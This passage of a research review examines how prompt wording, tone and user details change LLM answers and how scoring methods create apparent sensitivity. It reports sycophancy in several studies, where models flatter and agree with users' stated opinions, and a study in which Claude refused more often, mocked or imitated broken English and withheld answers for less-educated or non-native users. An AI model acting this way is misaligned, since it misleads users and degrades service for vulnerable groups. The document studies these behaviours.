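The two large gaps in the May results are unlikely to be chance. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a question-by-question comparison found that flattery scored 10.4 points below neutral, far more than the choice of questions could explain. Yet the model's gap between the best and worst tone fell from 12.5 points in May to 3.0 in July, and GPT-5-nano's fell from 11.1 to 0.8. Step-by-step reasoning may have made the models less sensitive to tone, but the phrases also changed, and "neutral" went from no phrase to a 20-word instruction. The two experiments can't separate the effects of these changes.

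The July phrases differ in their instructions as well as their tone. The rude one includes instructions to answer immediately and not "give any extra text", while the polite one includes a request to evaluate the question carefully. GPT-4o's answers averaged 223 tokens after the rude phrase and 291 after the flattering one, possibly because the model followed the instruction to leave out extra text. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ranged from 1,222 tokens after the neutral phrase to 2,195 after the polite one. Developers usually pay by the token, so phrasing affected the cost of an answer much more than its accuracy.

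According to Dobariya and Kumar, *Does Tone Change the Answer?* found that GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout mostly did better with neutral or very friendly prompts than with very rude ones. Rudeness significantly lowered accuracy only for GPT and Llama, in some humanities tasks, and tone had little effect on Gemini.

The Wharton group of Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested Brin's claim in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* and found that neither threats nor offers of a tip had a meaningful effect on performance on difficult benchmarks. They tested nine prompt variations on five models, with nearly 5,000 trials per prompt for each model, according to Aktagon's summary, *Do Threats and Tips Actually Improve AI Performance?* (2026). The newest model was o4-mini, from 2025. Performance on some questions again changed considerably, by up to 36% according to Search Engine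 Journal, but Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which ones.

### Opinions and agreement

A user's opinion affects a model's answers much more consistently than a "please" or an insult does. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to favour what the user seems to want to hear over a balanced or critical answer, can make its answers less accurate. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which users' opinions overrode models' learned knowledge, whether or not the user claimed to be an expert. It also cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which asking "Are you sure?" led models to abandon correct answers.

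In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied how the form of a message affects sycophancy. They started with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. A language model turned each question into ten messages that stated an opinion plainly, as a belief ("I believe that ...") or as a conviction ("I am convinced that ..."). The messages either asserted or denied the claim, and some attributed the opinion to "the user" instead of "I".

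GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times, in 150 to 200 words. Two LLM judges scored every answer from 0 to 3 on five signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and avoiding disagreement, for a maximum of 15. Answers to questions scored close to zero, and answers to opinions scored markedly higher, by 24 percentage points according to the paper. If that means 24% of the 15-point scale, or 3.6 points, it is hard to reconcile with the median score of 1 across all answers, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

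Part of the difference in sycophancy between questions and opinions comes from the scoring, because a plain question contains no opinion for the model to agree with too readily. Comparisons among opinions avoid this problem. Sycophancy was lowest for plain statements, clearly higher for beliefs and slightly higher again for convictions. It was also higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes". GPT-4o was the most sycophantic of the three models and GPT-5 the least. Medical and mental-health topics drew less sycophancy than hobbies and relationships.

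Dubois and colleagues also tried having the model restate an opinion as a question before answering. This lowered sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when a separate model did the restating. They caution that the prompts were synthetic and each exchange was a single message. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment measures agreement rather than errors.

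Willison (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic, Claude's developer, on how often Claude is sycophantic in practice. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

The link between certainty and agreement is less simple in newer models. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models, including several released in September 2026, on 20 personal decisions such as naming a cat. The models could reply only "yes" or "no". Parikh phrased each decision as a neutral question and as a statement ending in "right?" or "maybe?", and tested both options so that a model's preference for one would cancel out. The table shows how often the models said yes.

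| Neutral question | Neutral | "..., right?" | "..., maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after a sentence that names both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

In all three versions, the models agreed more with the hesitant "maybe?" than with the confident "right?". Part of that gap may come from the meaning, since a model can agree that each of two names is maybe the better one without contradicting itself. The effect of "right?" depends on the neutral wording it is compared with. Compared with "Is Luna the better choice?", 35 models agreed significantly less when the user added "right?" and eight agreed significantly more. Compared with "Should I go with Luna?", 81 agreed less and none more. Someone who tested only one neutral wording could therefore describe the same models as resistant to pressure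 or as roughly balanced, depending on which wording they chose.

Newer releases generally resisted "right?" more strongly, but this resistance did not extend to other ways of showing a preference. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. Compared with the neutral question, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less when the user added "right?", but 48 points more when the user had settled on the name. Parikh can't distinguish a "no" from a refusal to choose, and people don't usually get advice in one-word replies. Still, the "settled" result matches that of Dubois and colleagues, and it holds for current models.

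### A broad test with few prompts

Trainees on an AI safety course spent five days in 2026 testing whether rephrasing prompts changes a wider range of behaviour. They used GPT-4o mini to write 26 variations of each original prompt, some changing the layout or spelling and others the tone, sentiment or framing. Fourteen models answered each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times, and LLM judges scored the replies for dishonesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy.

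The effects were mostly inconsistent. A variation that raised a score for one model or test often lowered it for another, and larger changes of framing did not reliably have larger effects than typing errors. On the sycophancy test, most models' scores varied more across rewordings than across repeats of the original prompt, so the wording did have some effect. Only hypothetical framing consistently raised sycophancy. The increase was largest in the less capable models, although a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that trend.

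The design can't show much more than that, because the tests for dishonesty and persuasion used two original prompts each and the one for sycophancy used three. If a variation had no general effect and raised or lowered each prompt's score at random, all three sycophancy prompts would still move the same way a quarter of the time, or for six or seven of the 26 variations. Agreement among 14 models doesn't solve this, since they all answered the same three prompts and may react the same way to some detail in them. There were also few repeats. On the two tests with yes-or-no scores, the measured rate of a behaviour that occurs half the time has a standard error of 25 percentage points over four attempts. The hypothetical framing result is a reason to run a larger experiment, and the mixed results elsewhere are not evidence that tone and framing have no effect.

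### What a model is told about the user

A prompt can also carry information about the person asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether this information changes the quality of answers to factual questions. They put a short biography of the user before each question, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin, and compared the answers with those to the same questions without a biography.

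GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The correct answers do not depend on the asker's level of education.

On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Llama and Claude were all significantly less accurate for users with less education and for users who were not native speakers of English. On SciQ, Claude did significantly worse for less educated users. The evidence of a drop was weaker for Llama, and GPT-4's drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and not native speakers. Among highly educated users, country of origin made essentially no difference for GPT-4 and Llama, but Claude did significantly worse for users from Iran on both tests.

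These losses systematically affect identifiable groups, unlike the swings between "please" and "I order". An average over all users would hide one group's loss.

Some of Claude's loss came from refusals, which count as incorrect. It refused 11% of the questions from less educated users who were not native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The difference could account for up to 7 points of lost accuracy. GPT-4 and Llama refused the same users less than 2% of the time. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in 44% of those Claude gave to less educated users. For some less educated users from Iran or Russia, Claude also withheld answers on topics such as nuclear power and anatomy that it gave to others.

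The experiment probably exaggerates what an ordinary user would encounter. A language model wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these tend towards caricature. Few people introduce themselves before asking a science question. The questions kept their original wording, so the results don't show that a grammatical mistake in a question would have the same effect as a biography describing the writer as uneducated. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and later training may have reduced or removed the difference.

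A related effect appears when the prompt assigns a role to the model instead of the user. Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights* summarises a study in which telling a model to act as an expert did not reliably improve its accuracy, while telling it to act as a layperson or a young child often lowered it. The lower accuracy may just come from the model playing its assigned role, whereas a user who mentions their schooling has not asked for a worse answer.

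Personal details can also reach a model without the user retyping them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point to ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores information about a user across conversations to tailor later replies. A remark about schooling or nationality in one conversation could become part of the prompt for an unrelated question weeks later.

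## Whether the variation lies in the model or in the scoring

A new wording can lower a model's score because the model chooses a different answer, or because it gives the same answer in a form the grading program doesn't recognise. A person chatting with the model would care about the first but might not notice the second. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the prompt sensitivity in published work comes from the scoring rather than the model.

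### Correct answers that lose marks

Two of their templates show how this can happen. Suppose an evaluator puts the multiple-choice train question, whose correct option is B, into both. One template labels the options A) to D) and ends with "Response:", so the model replies "B". The other labels them [A] to [D] and ends with an instruction to respond with "Option [choice]", so the model replies "Option B". A grading program that compares only the reply's first character with the key would mark "Option B" wrong, because it starts with "O". Under this grading, a model that chose the correct option on 80 of 100 such questions and always followed the instruction would score 80% with the first template and zero with the second.

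Option probabilities can also be misleading. After the second template, the most probable next token is "Option", so the relative probabilities of the four letters at that point may be a poor predictor of which one the model would choose.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models, the newest from April 2025, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They used greedy decoding, so sampling randomness should account for little of the variation. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, they compared scores from option probabilities with scores from an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the model's written reply, and it marked whether the reply matched the correct answer.

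The most striking result is for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, a school science test. When scored by option probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When scored by the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, but 12 scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so 17 is probably a mistake for 1.7.) For Llama-2-7B, an older model, switching to the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%.

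Rankings also became steadier. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, for the same models under both methods.

| Benchmark | Models | Option probabilities or matching | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The judge made no difference on MATH, where the grading program already simplifies expressions and recognises equivalent ones. A well-written program can do as well as a judge. NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, scores answers by word overlap, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the correct answer is "50 years". Kostić and colleagues likewise found smaller losses on SQuAD when they scored answers by meaning than when they required an exact match.

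On GPQA Diamond, the correlation among four models was only 0.50, so their order still changed a good deal from one template to another, even when the judge scored the answers.

### Scoring several phrasings of each option

Judges cost money and need written replies. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) still uses option probabilities, which are cheaper, but changes what the program scores. Its method, ParaEval, is for benchmarks where the program adds up the token probabilities of each option's full text. A model may have learned a fact and still give a low probability to the benchmark's wording of it.

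For each option $a_i$, a language model writes up to five alternative phrasings. The program calculates the log-probability of the original and of every alternative, keeps the highest for each option, and picks the option with the highest result:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_i\ \max_j\ \log P\big(a_i^{(j)}\mid q\big)$$

The correct answer to an ARC-Easy question about a relationship between species is "parasite-host". A small model gave this option a log-probability of −4.2, lower than the −3.6 it gave the wrong option "mutualism". But it gave the alternative phrasing "parasitism" −0.5, so ParaEval, which also scores alternative phrasings, marks the model correct. The wrong options need alternatives too. When Janeiro and colleagues rephrased only the correct option, one model's MMLU accuracy rose from 33.3% to 62.5%, largely because only the correct option had several phrasings that could score highest.

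To test the method, they trained pairs of English and Spanish models from scratch on the same documents, translated for the Spanish models. Since the content was the same, a gap between a pair's scores should mostly come from phrasing. Under standard scoring, the English models led by up to 3.8 points, with the largest gap on MMLU. ParaEval cut every gap on the four multiple-choice benchmarks to about half a point or less. They also compared two English models, one of them trained on text translated into Spanish and back. On HellaSwag, standard scoring put one model 4.4 points ahead, while ParaEval put the other ahead by just over a point.

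Larger gaps remained elsewhere. For four existing models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, the gap between English and Spanish on ARC-Challenge was 4.0 to 12.2 points with standard scoring and 2.7 to 9.9 with ParaEval. Those models were probably trained on much more English than Spanish, so some of the remaining gap may be a real difference in ability. On TriviaQA, where models write their answers, accepting more phrasings of the correct answer reduced the 3-billion-parameter models' gap only from 8.9 to 6.6 points. Scoring with three LLM judges together brought all the TriviaQA gaps below 2 points.

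ParaEval also turned some right answers wrong. For the smallest English model on ARC-Easy, 149 answers changed from right to wrong and 102 from wrong to right, together about a tenth of the test. In one question, the model had correctly chosen "They slow down" over "They speed up". When the options were reworded as "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", it narrowly chose the wrong one. The model may have answered the original question correctly more because of the phrasing than because it knew the answer.

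The method supports the artefact argument, but less directly than Hua and colleagues' experiment, because Janeiro and colleagues measured gaps between models rather than how much one model's score varies across prompts. Keeping the best phrasing is also a generous test, since the model only has to prefer the right answer in one of the phrasings. When they averaged over the phrasings instead, the English–Spanish gap for the smallest models on ARC-Easy grew from 2.3 to 4.8 points. Models trained on the same content can therefore still differ in how well they handle unfamiliar wording.

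### Answers that change even when people mark them

Hua and colleagues also had three students check each of 3,600 answers against the key. These were one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The judge's grades matched the students' majority verdict closely on five benchmarks, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 or more (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). On NarrativeQA kappa was 0.67, but the students agreed with each other only slightly better than that.

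This check matters because a lenient LLM judge could hide real differences, and one that accepted every reply would reduce the variance to zero. The judge's marks closely matched the human ones, so leniency is unlikely to explain most of the results, at least for the two models whose answers the students marked.

The same marks are also the best evidence that some sensitivity is real. On 73% of the questions, the students gave the same verdict under all 12 templates, which Hua and colleagues take as a sign that templates have minimal impact. But on the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the model was right. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was 48%.

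Their agreement figures can be compared with Romanou and colleagues' brittleness score, the share of variance that arises within questions. When marks are 0 or 1, the score equals $(1-\kappa)(k-1)/k$, where $\kappa$ is Fleiss' kappa for agreement between templates and $k$ is the number of templates. This gives between 19% and 30% for the six benchmarks, compared with about half for most open models in Romanou and colleagues' study. That study used harsher changes, so the gap isn't all due to scoring. Still, even 19% is a large share to remain after people have marked the answers by hand.

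A standard deviation of 0.5 points is compatible with this, because changes on individual questions can cancel out, as they do in Grid A. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge stayed almost the same across templates, but its mark changed on 7 of the 50 questions the students checked.

Another weakness of the multiple-choice comparison is that changing the scoring method also changed the output being scored, from option probabilities to the written reply. The fall from 28 points to 0.5 shows that option probabilities are a poor guide to what Gemma-2 would write, but it doesn't show that the earlier method scored answers wrongly that the judge scored correctly.

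### Judges react to wording too

If a judge replaces a rigid program, the judge's sensitivity to wording also affects the scores. *JudgeSense* tests this with 25 judges and 880 items, using pairs of plain instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Coherence rating was the least stable of its four tasks, even when the analysis reduced the five-point scale to two grades. Factual verdicts were more stable, and they are closer to what Hua and colleagues asked of their judge. They also gave it the correct answer, which makes the task easier.

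An earlier version of the benchmark, since withdrawn, shows how easily a scoring fault can be mistaken for prompt sensitivity. One of its templates reversed the meaning of the answers, so a judge that made the same judgment under both templates appeared to contradict itself. This inflated the measured disagreement for every judge.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, report much larger effects. They had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each judging prompt, for tasks such as marking answers against a key, rating dialogue and comparing texts. Five models then acted as judges on 12 datasets, at a temperature close to zero. With 33 combinations of dataset and task, five judges and five versions of each prompt, there were 825 conditions.

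When the judges ran five times on the same prompt, Fleiss' kappa was 0.89. Across the five wordings it fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, although the averages in its main table come to 0.40. Ten human annotators working from the same paraphrased instructions reached 0.80. The researchers rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison may not be exact.

Either figure is a large loss, but the loss varied greatly by task and judge. Agreement averaged 0.26 for the overall quality of a dialogue, 0.47 for the correctness of an answer and 0.69 for whether the evidence supported it. Agreement on correctness was 0.85 when GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, close to the level for an identical prompt. This form of kappa also counts a 7 and an 8 on a ten-point scale as a complete disagreement, so judges look less stable on graded tasks than they would in a choice between right and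 wrong.

Some of the paraphrases may not have been equivalent. When people rated how closely the prompts matched in the evaluation they required, the average was 76 out of 100. The prompts present the criteria differently, and only some label the points on the scale, which gives the judge more information about what each score means.

Rewording the judging prompt could also change which model ranked first. Subasic and colleagues had one judge rank four models on 100 answers per task. On SQuAD, 43% of the rank positions changed between prompts, while on one set of dialogues none did. With only 100 answers, near-ties between models could account for some of these changes. No prompt was best on every dataset. The changes in individual verdicts again mostly cancelled out, and the correlation with human ratings differed by at most 0.02 between the default prompt and the best one.

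As a remedy, they propose prompting the judge with five wordings and keeping a verdict only if more than half of the answers agree. On three datasets, these verdicts correlated with human ratings at 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55, compared with 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54 for a plain average of the five answers. But the vote leaves out items without a majority, which made up 41% of cases on graded scales and are presumably the hardest to judge. When they used the average for those items, the correlations became 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, so the vote did worse than averaging on two of the datasets.

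To save money, the study trained a small classifier to predict when the first verdict would match the majority, and it estimates that this cuts the average number of calls from five to about two. The estimate applies the classifier's success rate on stable verdicts to every case. On graded scales, 56% of first verdicts did not match a majority, and the classifier correctly sends 85% of unstable cases for more calls, so the average there would be nearer three. The study also didn't compare five wordings with five repeats of one wording at a higher temperature, so some of the benefit may come from asking more often.

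### Knowing the answer and following the format

A model can give the right answer in the wrong format. *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) measured format errors and wrong answers separately. Eight open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters sorted 4,000 news items into four categories. They had to reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with three fields: the category, a supporting quotation and a list of three telling phrases. Each model ran three times on a base prompt and three times on each of three paraphrases of it.

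Five of the models kept both the category and the format fairly stable. The table shows two that didn't. "Readable" means that a program could extract valid JSON from the reply, and the last column shows how often the category matched the one given with the base prompt.

| Model | Prompt | Readable | Same category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 98.6% | |
| | Paraphrase 1 | 31.2% | 94.1% |
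| | Paraphrase 2 | 97.9% | 95.4% |
| | Paraphrase 3 | 30.9% | 95.3% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Base | 94.7% | |
| | Paraphrase 1 | 14.8% | 82.7% |
| | Paraphrase 2 | 27.8% | 91.9% |
| | Paraphrase 3 | 96.0% | 93.9% |

Sampling randomness can't explain the collapses. In three runs of the base prompt, Qwen's reply was readable every time for 98.4% of the news items, and LLaMA's for 89.8%. Maiti and Chowdhury still recovered most of the categories because they also looked for them in replies whose JSON was broken. In their example, Qwen correctly labelled a story about golf's Ryder Cup as sport, but wrote the three phrases without the brackets that would make them a list.

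That example points to a flaw in the paraphrases. The base prompt and paraphrase 2 say that the phrases must be a "list", but paraphrases 1 and 3, the two that broke Qwen's output, omit the word. Part of Qwen's apparent sensitivity to wording may therefore be a response to a missing instruction. LLaMA's results don't fit this explanation, since it did well with paraphrase 3 and badly with paraphrase 2.

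A person could easily understand the golf story's label, and an LLM judge would probably accept it, but software might not be able to read it. Suppose a news site uses Qwen to sort 4,000 stories. Its software could read about 3,940 of the replies with the base prompt but only about 1,250 with paraphrase 1. The site would have to discard the rest, ask the model again or write code to repair them. For the site, this is a real failure of the model, and a scoring method that overlooked it would be misleading.

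How bad the failure looks also depends on how strict the software is about extra text. All the prompts told the models to output only JSON, but just 13.6% of Qwen's replies to the base prompt did so. The 98.6% figure also counts replies with extra text around the JSON. A program that rejected any extra text would have rejected 86.4% of the replies to the base prompt too.

### Rescoring the same answers

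An experiment could separate variation in the model from variation in the scoring by holding the model's output fixed while changing the scoring method. An evaluator would put the same questions to a model in several wordings, repeat each prompt several times, and save every reply. The evaluator would then score the saved replies by exact match, with a more flexible program, with an LLM judge and, for a sample, with human graders. For each method, the evaluator would calculate the variance from wording after removing sampling randomness.

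Suppose this variance is 0.10 under exact match and 0.04 when people mark the same replies. Roughly 60% of the apparent sensitivity then comes from exact match, and the rest from changes in what the model answered. If the variance were 0.02 under the judge's marks, the judge would be missing some of those changes. The evaluator should also have the judge mark each reply under several wordings of its own instructions, because any disagreement between those marks comes from the judge. Option probabilities need a separate check, for which the evaluator can save them from the same prompts and count how often the model goes on to write the most probable option.

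Parts of this work already exist. Maiti and Chowdhury applied strict and relaxed readings to the same saved replies, but they report only whether the categories agreed between prompts, not whether they were correct. Hua and colleagues collected human marks for every template, but only for 50 questions and one model per benchmark. Extending their marking would not take especially long, since each of their three students marked all 3,600 answers in about six hours.

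## Why wording changes answers and what reduces the effect

Some of the variation remains when people grade the answers, so part of the cause must lie in the model. Researchers have proposed causes at every stage, from splitting text into tokens to training the model. The most convincing evidence comes from experiments that change only the suspected cause and check whether the answers change. A remedy's success is weaker evidence, because some remedies, such as averaging over several wordings, would help whatever the cause.

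### The same text in different tokens

Most models use byte-pair encoding to build tokens. It starts from the smallest units of text and repeatedly merges neighbouring pairs, following an ordered list of merge rules learned from a large collection of text. Common words usually end up as a single token. A typing error can block a merge, so "mintues" may reach the model as several fragments instead of the token for "minutes". Deleting a space can fuse two words into one token.

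In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model, about "The Nitrome", a game studio. The model received the name as two tokens, "Nit" and "rome", and answered sensibly. When they removed the space, "TheNitrome" became a single token and the model wrote about curry. Li and colleagues call a vocabulary entry a glitch token if a model can't reliably repeat it, spell it or count its characters. They found 7,895 among the 182,517 entries in three vocabularies.

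Removing the space changes the text as well as the tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) changed only the tokens. Their program replaces a glitch token with others that spell the same characters. In one example, a model described "fortawesome", an icon library, as a game about building forts, but gave a relevant answer after the program swapped the token. Across ten models, the swaps repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average.

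So the choice of tokens can cause a wrong answer by itself, but it is much less clear how often this happens in ordinary prompts. A token counts as a glitch if the model fails any of the three tests, and a model may understand a word without being able to count its letters. That may be why 17% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary counts as glitch tokens. In natural text containing glitch tokens, the swaps made the words that followed only 3.8% more predictable.

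Models can also fail on normal words that are split in an unusual way. Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merge rules that produce glitch tokens, which repaired 37% of Llama's glitch tokens but broke about 10% of its normal ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, deleting the rule for the fragment "rastructure" split "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then failed on a word it had previously handled. But they also cite several studies in which models tolerated unusual splits or even did better with them. Tokenisation is a proven cause of some failures, but nobody has shown how much of the harm from typing errors is due to it.

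A provider can use a lookup table like GlitchPatch's without altering the model. Developers can also vary how words are split into tokens during training, so that the model learns to handle the same word in different pieces. Users can't choose the tokens directly, but correcting a misspelling usually restores the familiar ones.

### A built-in preference for one answer

A template can also bias the model towards one answer regardless of the question. Zhao and colleagues identified three such biases in 2021, according to Sadrieh's review. With majority-label bias, the model favours the answer that occurs most often in the worked examples. With recency bias, it favours answers near the end of the prompt, and with common-token bias, it favours words that are frequent in the training text. Recency bias may help explain why Lu and colleagues could reduce accuracy to chance just by reordering the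 examples.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the bias by replacing the question with text that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would then give each answer the same probability. The method treats any difference as the template's bias and adjusts later predictions to remove it.

Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, using either of two templates. The numbers below are invented, and the calculation is a simple form of the adjustment. In each cell, the figure for "positive" comes first.

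| Step | Template 1 | Template 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for "N/A" | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| Probabilities for a real review | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.70 |
| Review divided by "N/A" | 0.86, 1.33 | 0.75, 1.17 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.39, 0.61 | 0.39, 0.61 |

Before calibration, the model classifies the review as positive with the first template and negative with the second. After calibration, it classifies the review as negative with both.

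The two columns end up identical because the example assumes that a template multiplies the odds of "positive" by the same factor for every review:

$$\frac{P(\text{positive}\mid x,t)}{P(\text{negative}\mid x,t)}=b_t\,e_x$$

Here $b_t$ is the bias of template $t$, and $e_x$ reflects the effect of review $x$ on the model's odds. In the "N/A" test, $b_t$ is 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, for the first template and 0.67 for the second. Dividing each template's odds for the review by its $b_t$ gives an $e_x$ of 0.64 for both templates.

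In practice, the best template often differs from question to question, so one correction per template can't remove an effect that helps some questions and hurts others. The method also assumes that "N/A" is neutral, although it might read as faintly negative in a film review.

Sadrieh describes two later variants. Batch Calibration estimates the bias from the model's predictions over a batch of unlabelled inputs, so the estimate could presumably be wrong if nearly all the reviews in the batch really were positive. PriDe shuffles the options of a few multiple-choice questions to estimate how much the model favours each option label. These methods need the model's probabilities and a fixed list of answers, so they can't help with free-text answers from a closed model. Listing the permitted answers in the prompt is simpler, and prompts that did so greatly reduced the variation in some of Pecher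 and colleagues' tests.

### What rewording does inside the model

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The last token's final hidden state determines which token is likely to come next. One proposed cause of prompt sensitivity is that two wordings of the same question do not lead to the similar hidden states one might expect if the model recognised them as the same question.

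Sadrieh cites a finding by Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, that models group prompts by shared words rather than shared meaning. If so, a model might group "When is the train due?" with "When is the rent due?" rather than with "What time do I get in?" Aissi and colleagues studied models that learn by trial and error to act in interactive environments, and found that the models overfit to the wording used in training, so they may choose different actions when the prompt is worded differently.

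*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses probes, small programs that read a model's hidden states, to test whether those states distinguish true statements from false ones. Across several model families and datasets, the distinction became less reliable after superficial changes to how the statements were presented. It was no more robust in models that usually answered correctly on standard tests. The paper concludes that brittle knowledge probably plays a key role in prompt sensitivity, but does not rule out other causes. However, a probe can fail because the same knowledge takes a different form in the hidden states, and the model may then still answer correctly.

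Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, followed prompts with the same meaning through the layers of 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. They used 12 templates and 500 questions from each dataset. Write $h_0$ and $h_1$ for the hidden states that two wordings produce at some layer, and $y$ for the correct answer. For small differences, calculus gives an approximate limit on how far the answer's log-probability can change:

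$$\big|\log P(y\mid h_1)-\log P(y\mid h_0)\big|\ \lesssim\ \big\|\nabla_h\log P(y\mid h_0)\big\|\cdot\big\|h_1-h_0\big\|$$

The first factor on the right measures how strongly the answer responds to small changes in the hidden state, and the second is the distance between the two hidden states. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last, and the limit rose with it. Liu and Chu conclude that language models move the hidden states of prompts with the same meaning farther apart. They contrast this with an image classifier, in which the representations of pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of its layers.

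The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. A high limit allows a large change in the answer but doesn't cause one. The distances are also hard to compare with the image classifier's, because Liu and Chu scaled each of the classifier's vectors to a length of 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. Hidden states in language models often grow longer with depth, so the distance between two of them can increase even if the angle between them stays the same.

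Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, found that hidden states also diverge with depth when prompts ask different things about the same text or image, such as its topic and its emotion, as they do for paraphrases. They modelled the switch from one question to the other as a geometric transformation of the hidden states, and that transformation stayed largely the same when they reworded the second question. This suggests that models do recognise some shared meaning across wordings.

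In a causal test, Liu and Chu forced the distance between two prompts' hidden states to zero at a chosen layer, and the answers became less sensitive to the template. This confirms that the effect of wording passes through those hidden states, but it doesn't explain why the states differ.

They also found that, on a dataset of open-ended instructions, typing errors moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then paraphrases. They attribute this order to tokenisation, because a typing error breaks up tokens that a paraphrase leaves intact. That is plausible, but unlike Tang and colleagues, they didn't hold the text fixed and change only the tokens.

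### Tracing individual wrong answers

*Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) investigates where a wrong answer begins. The researchers took 677 school mathematics problems and either changed the characters' names or rewrote numbers, for instance turning "$5" into "5 dollars". The answer went from right to wrong on 29% of the problems for Qwen2.5-7B, 34% for Llama-3-8B and 45% for Mistral-7B. These figures don't subtract answers that went from wrong to right. A program extracted each final answer, so some of the changes may come from the answer's format, such as "18 dollars" instead of "18".

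Researchers used activation patching on 60 failures per model, copying hidden states from the run on the original problem into the run on the reworded one. They patched one layer at a time, only at the positions where the tokens differed. This restored the right answer in 43 of Llama's failures, but only three of Mistral's and none of Qwen's. The effect of the wording seems to pass through a few places in Llama, where it can be interrupted, and to be spread more widely in the other two models.

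Knowing the location did not let Han and colleagues repair most failures. They calculated the average difference between the hidden states for original and reworded problems and used it to adjust the reworded runs. This recovered 12% of Llama's failures, 7% of Qwen's and 5% of Mistral's.

Switching off one component in a single layer, a cruder intervention, sometimes did better. It restored the right answer in 46 of Llama's 60 failures and 29 of Qwen's, counting success at any layer. Many of these answers may therefore have been near-ties that almost any disturbance could tip. That would fit the finding that the best wording often differs from question to question for no reason anyone can identify. The near-tie explanation is a conjecture, since the experiment didn't measure how close the answers were.

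In another case, a model seems to have reached the right answer internally but output a different one. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tests five wordings of a counting instruction on Llama-3.2-3B. The correct count is 10, but the model answered 14 with the original wording, 8 with two others and 10 with the remaining two. The study also converts the hidden states partway through the model into their most probable number. Just before layer 26, this number was 10 for both the original wording and a "how many" version, but only the "how many" version led to the right answer. The original wording must have affected something else in the model that later replaced the 10. The study traces the trigger to before layer 26 but doesn't identify a single mechanism.

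*Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports a similar pattern in factual questions. In its examples, the original and paraphrased questions differ little in the early and middle layers. In the later layers, the original increasingly favours the correct answer while the paraphrase shifts towards a wrong one. These are selected examples, so they show that late divergence happens but not how common it is.

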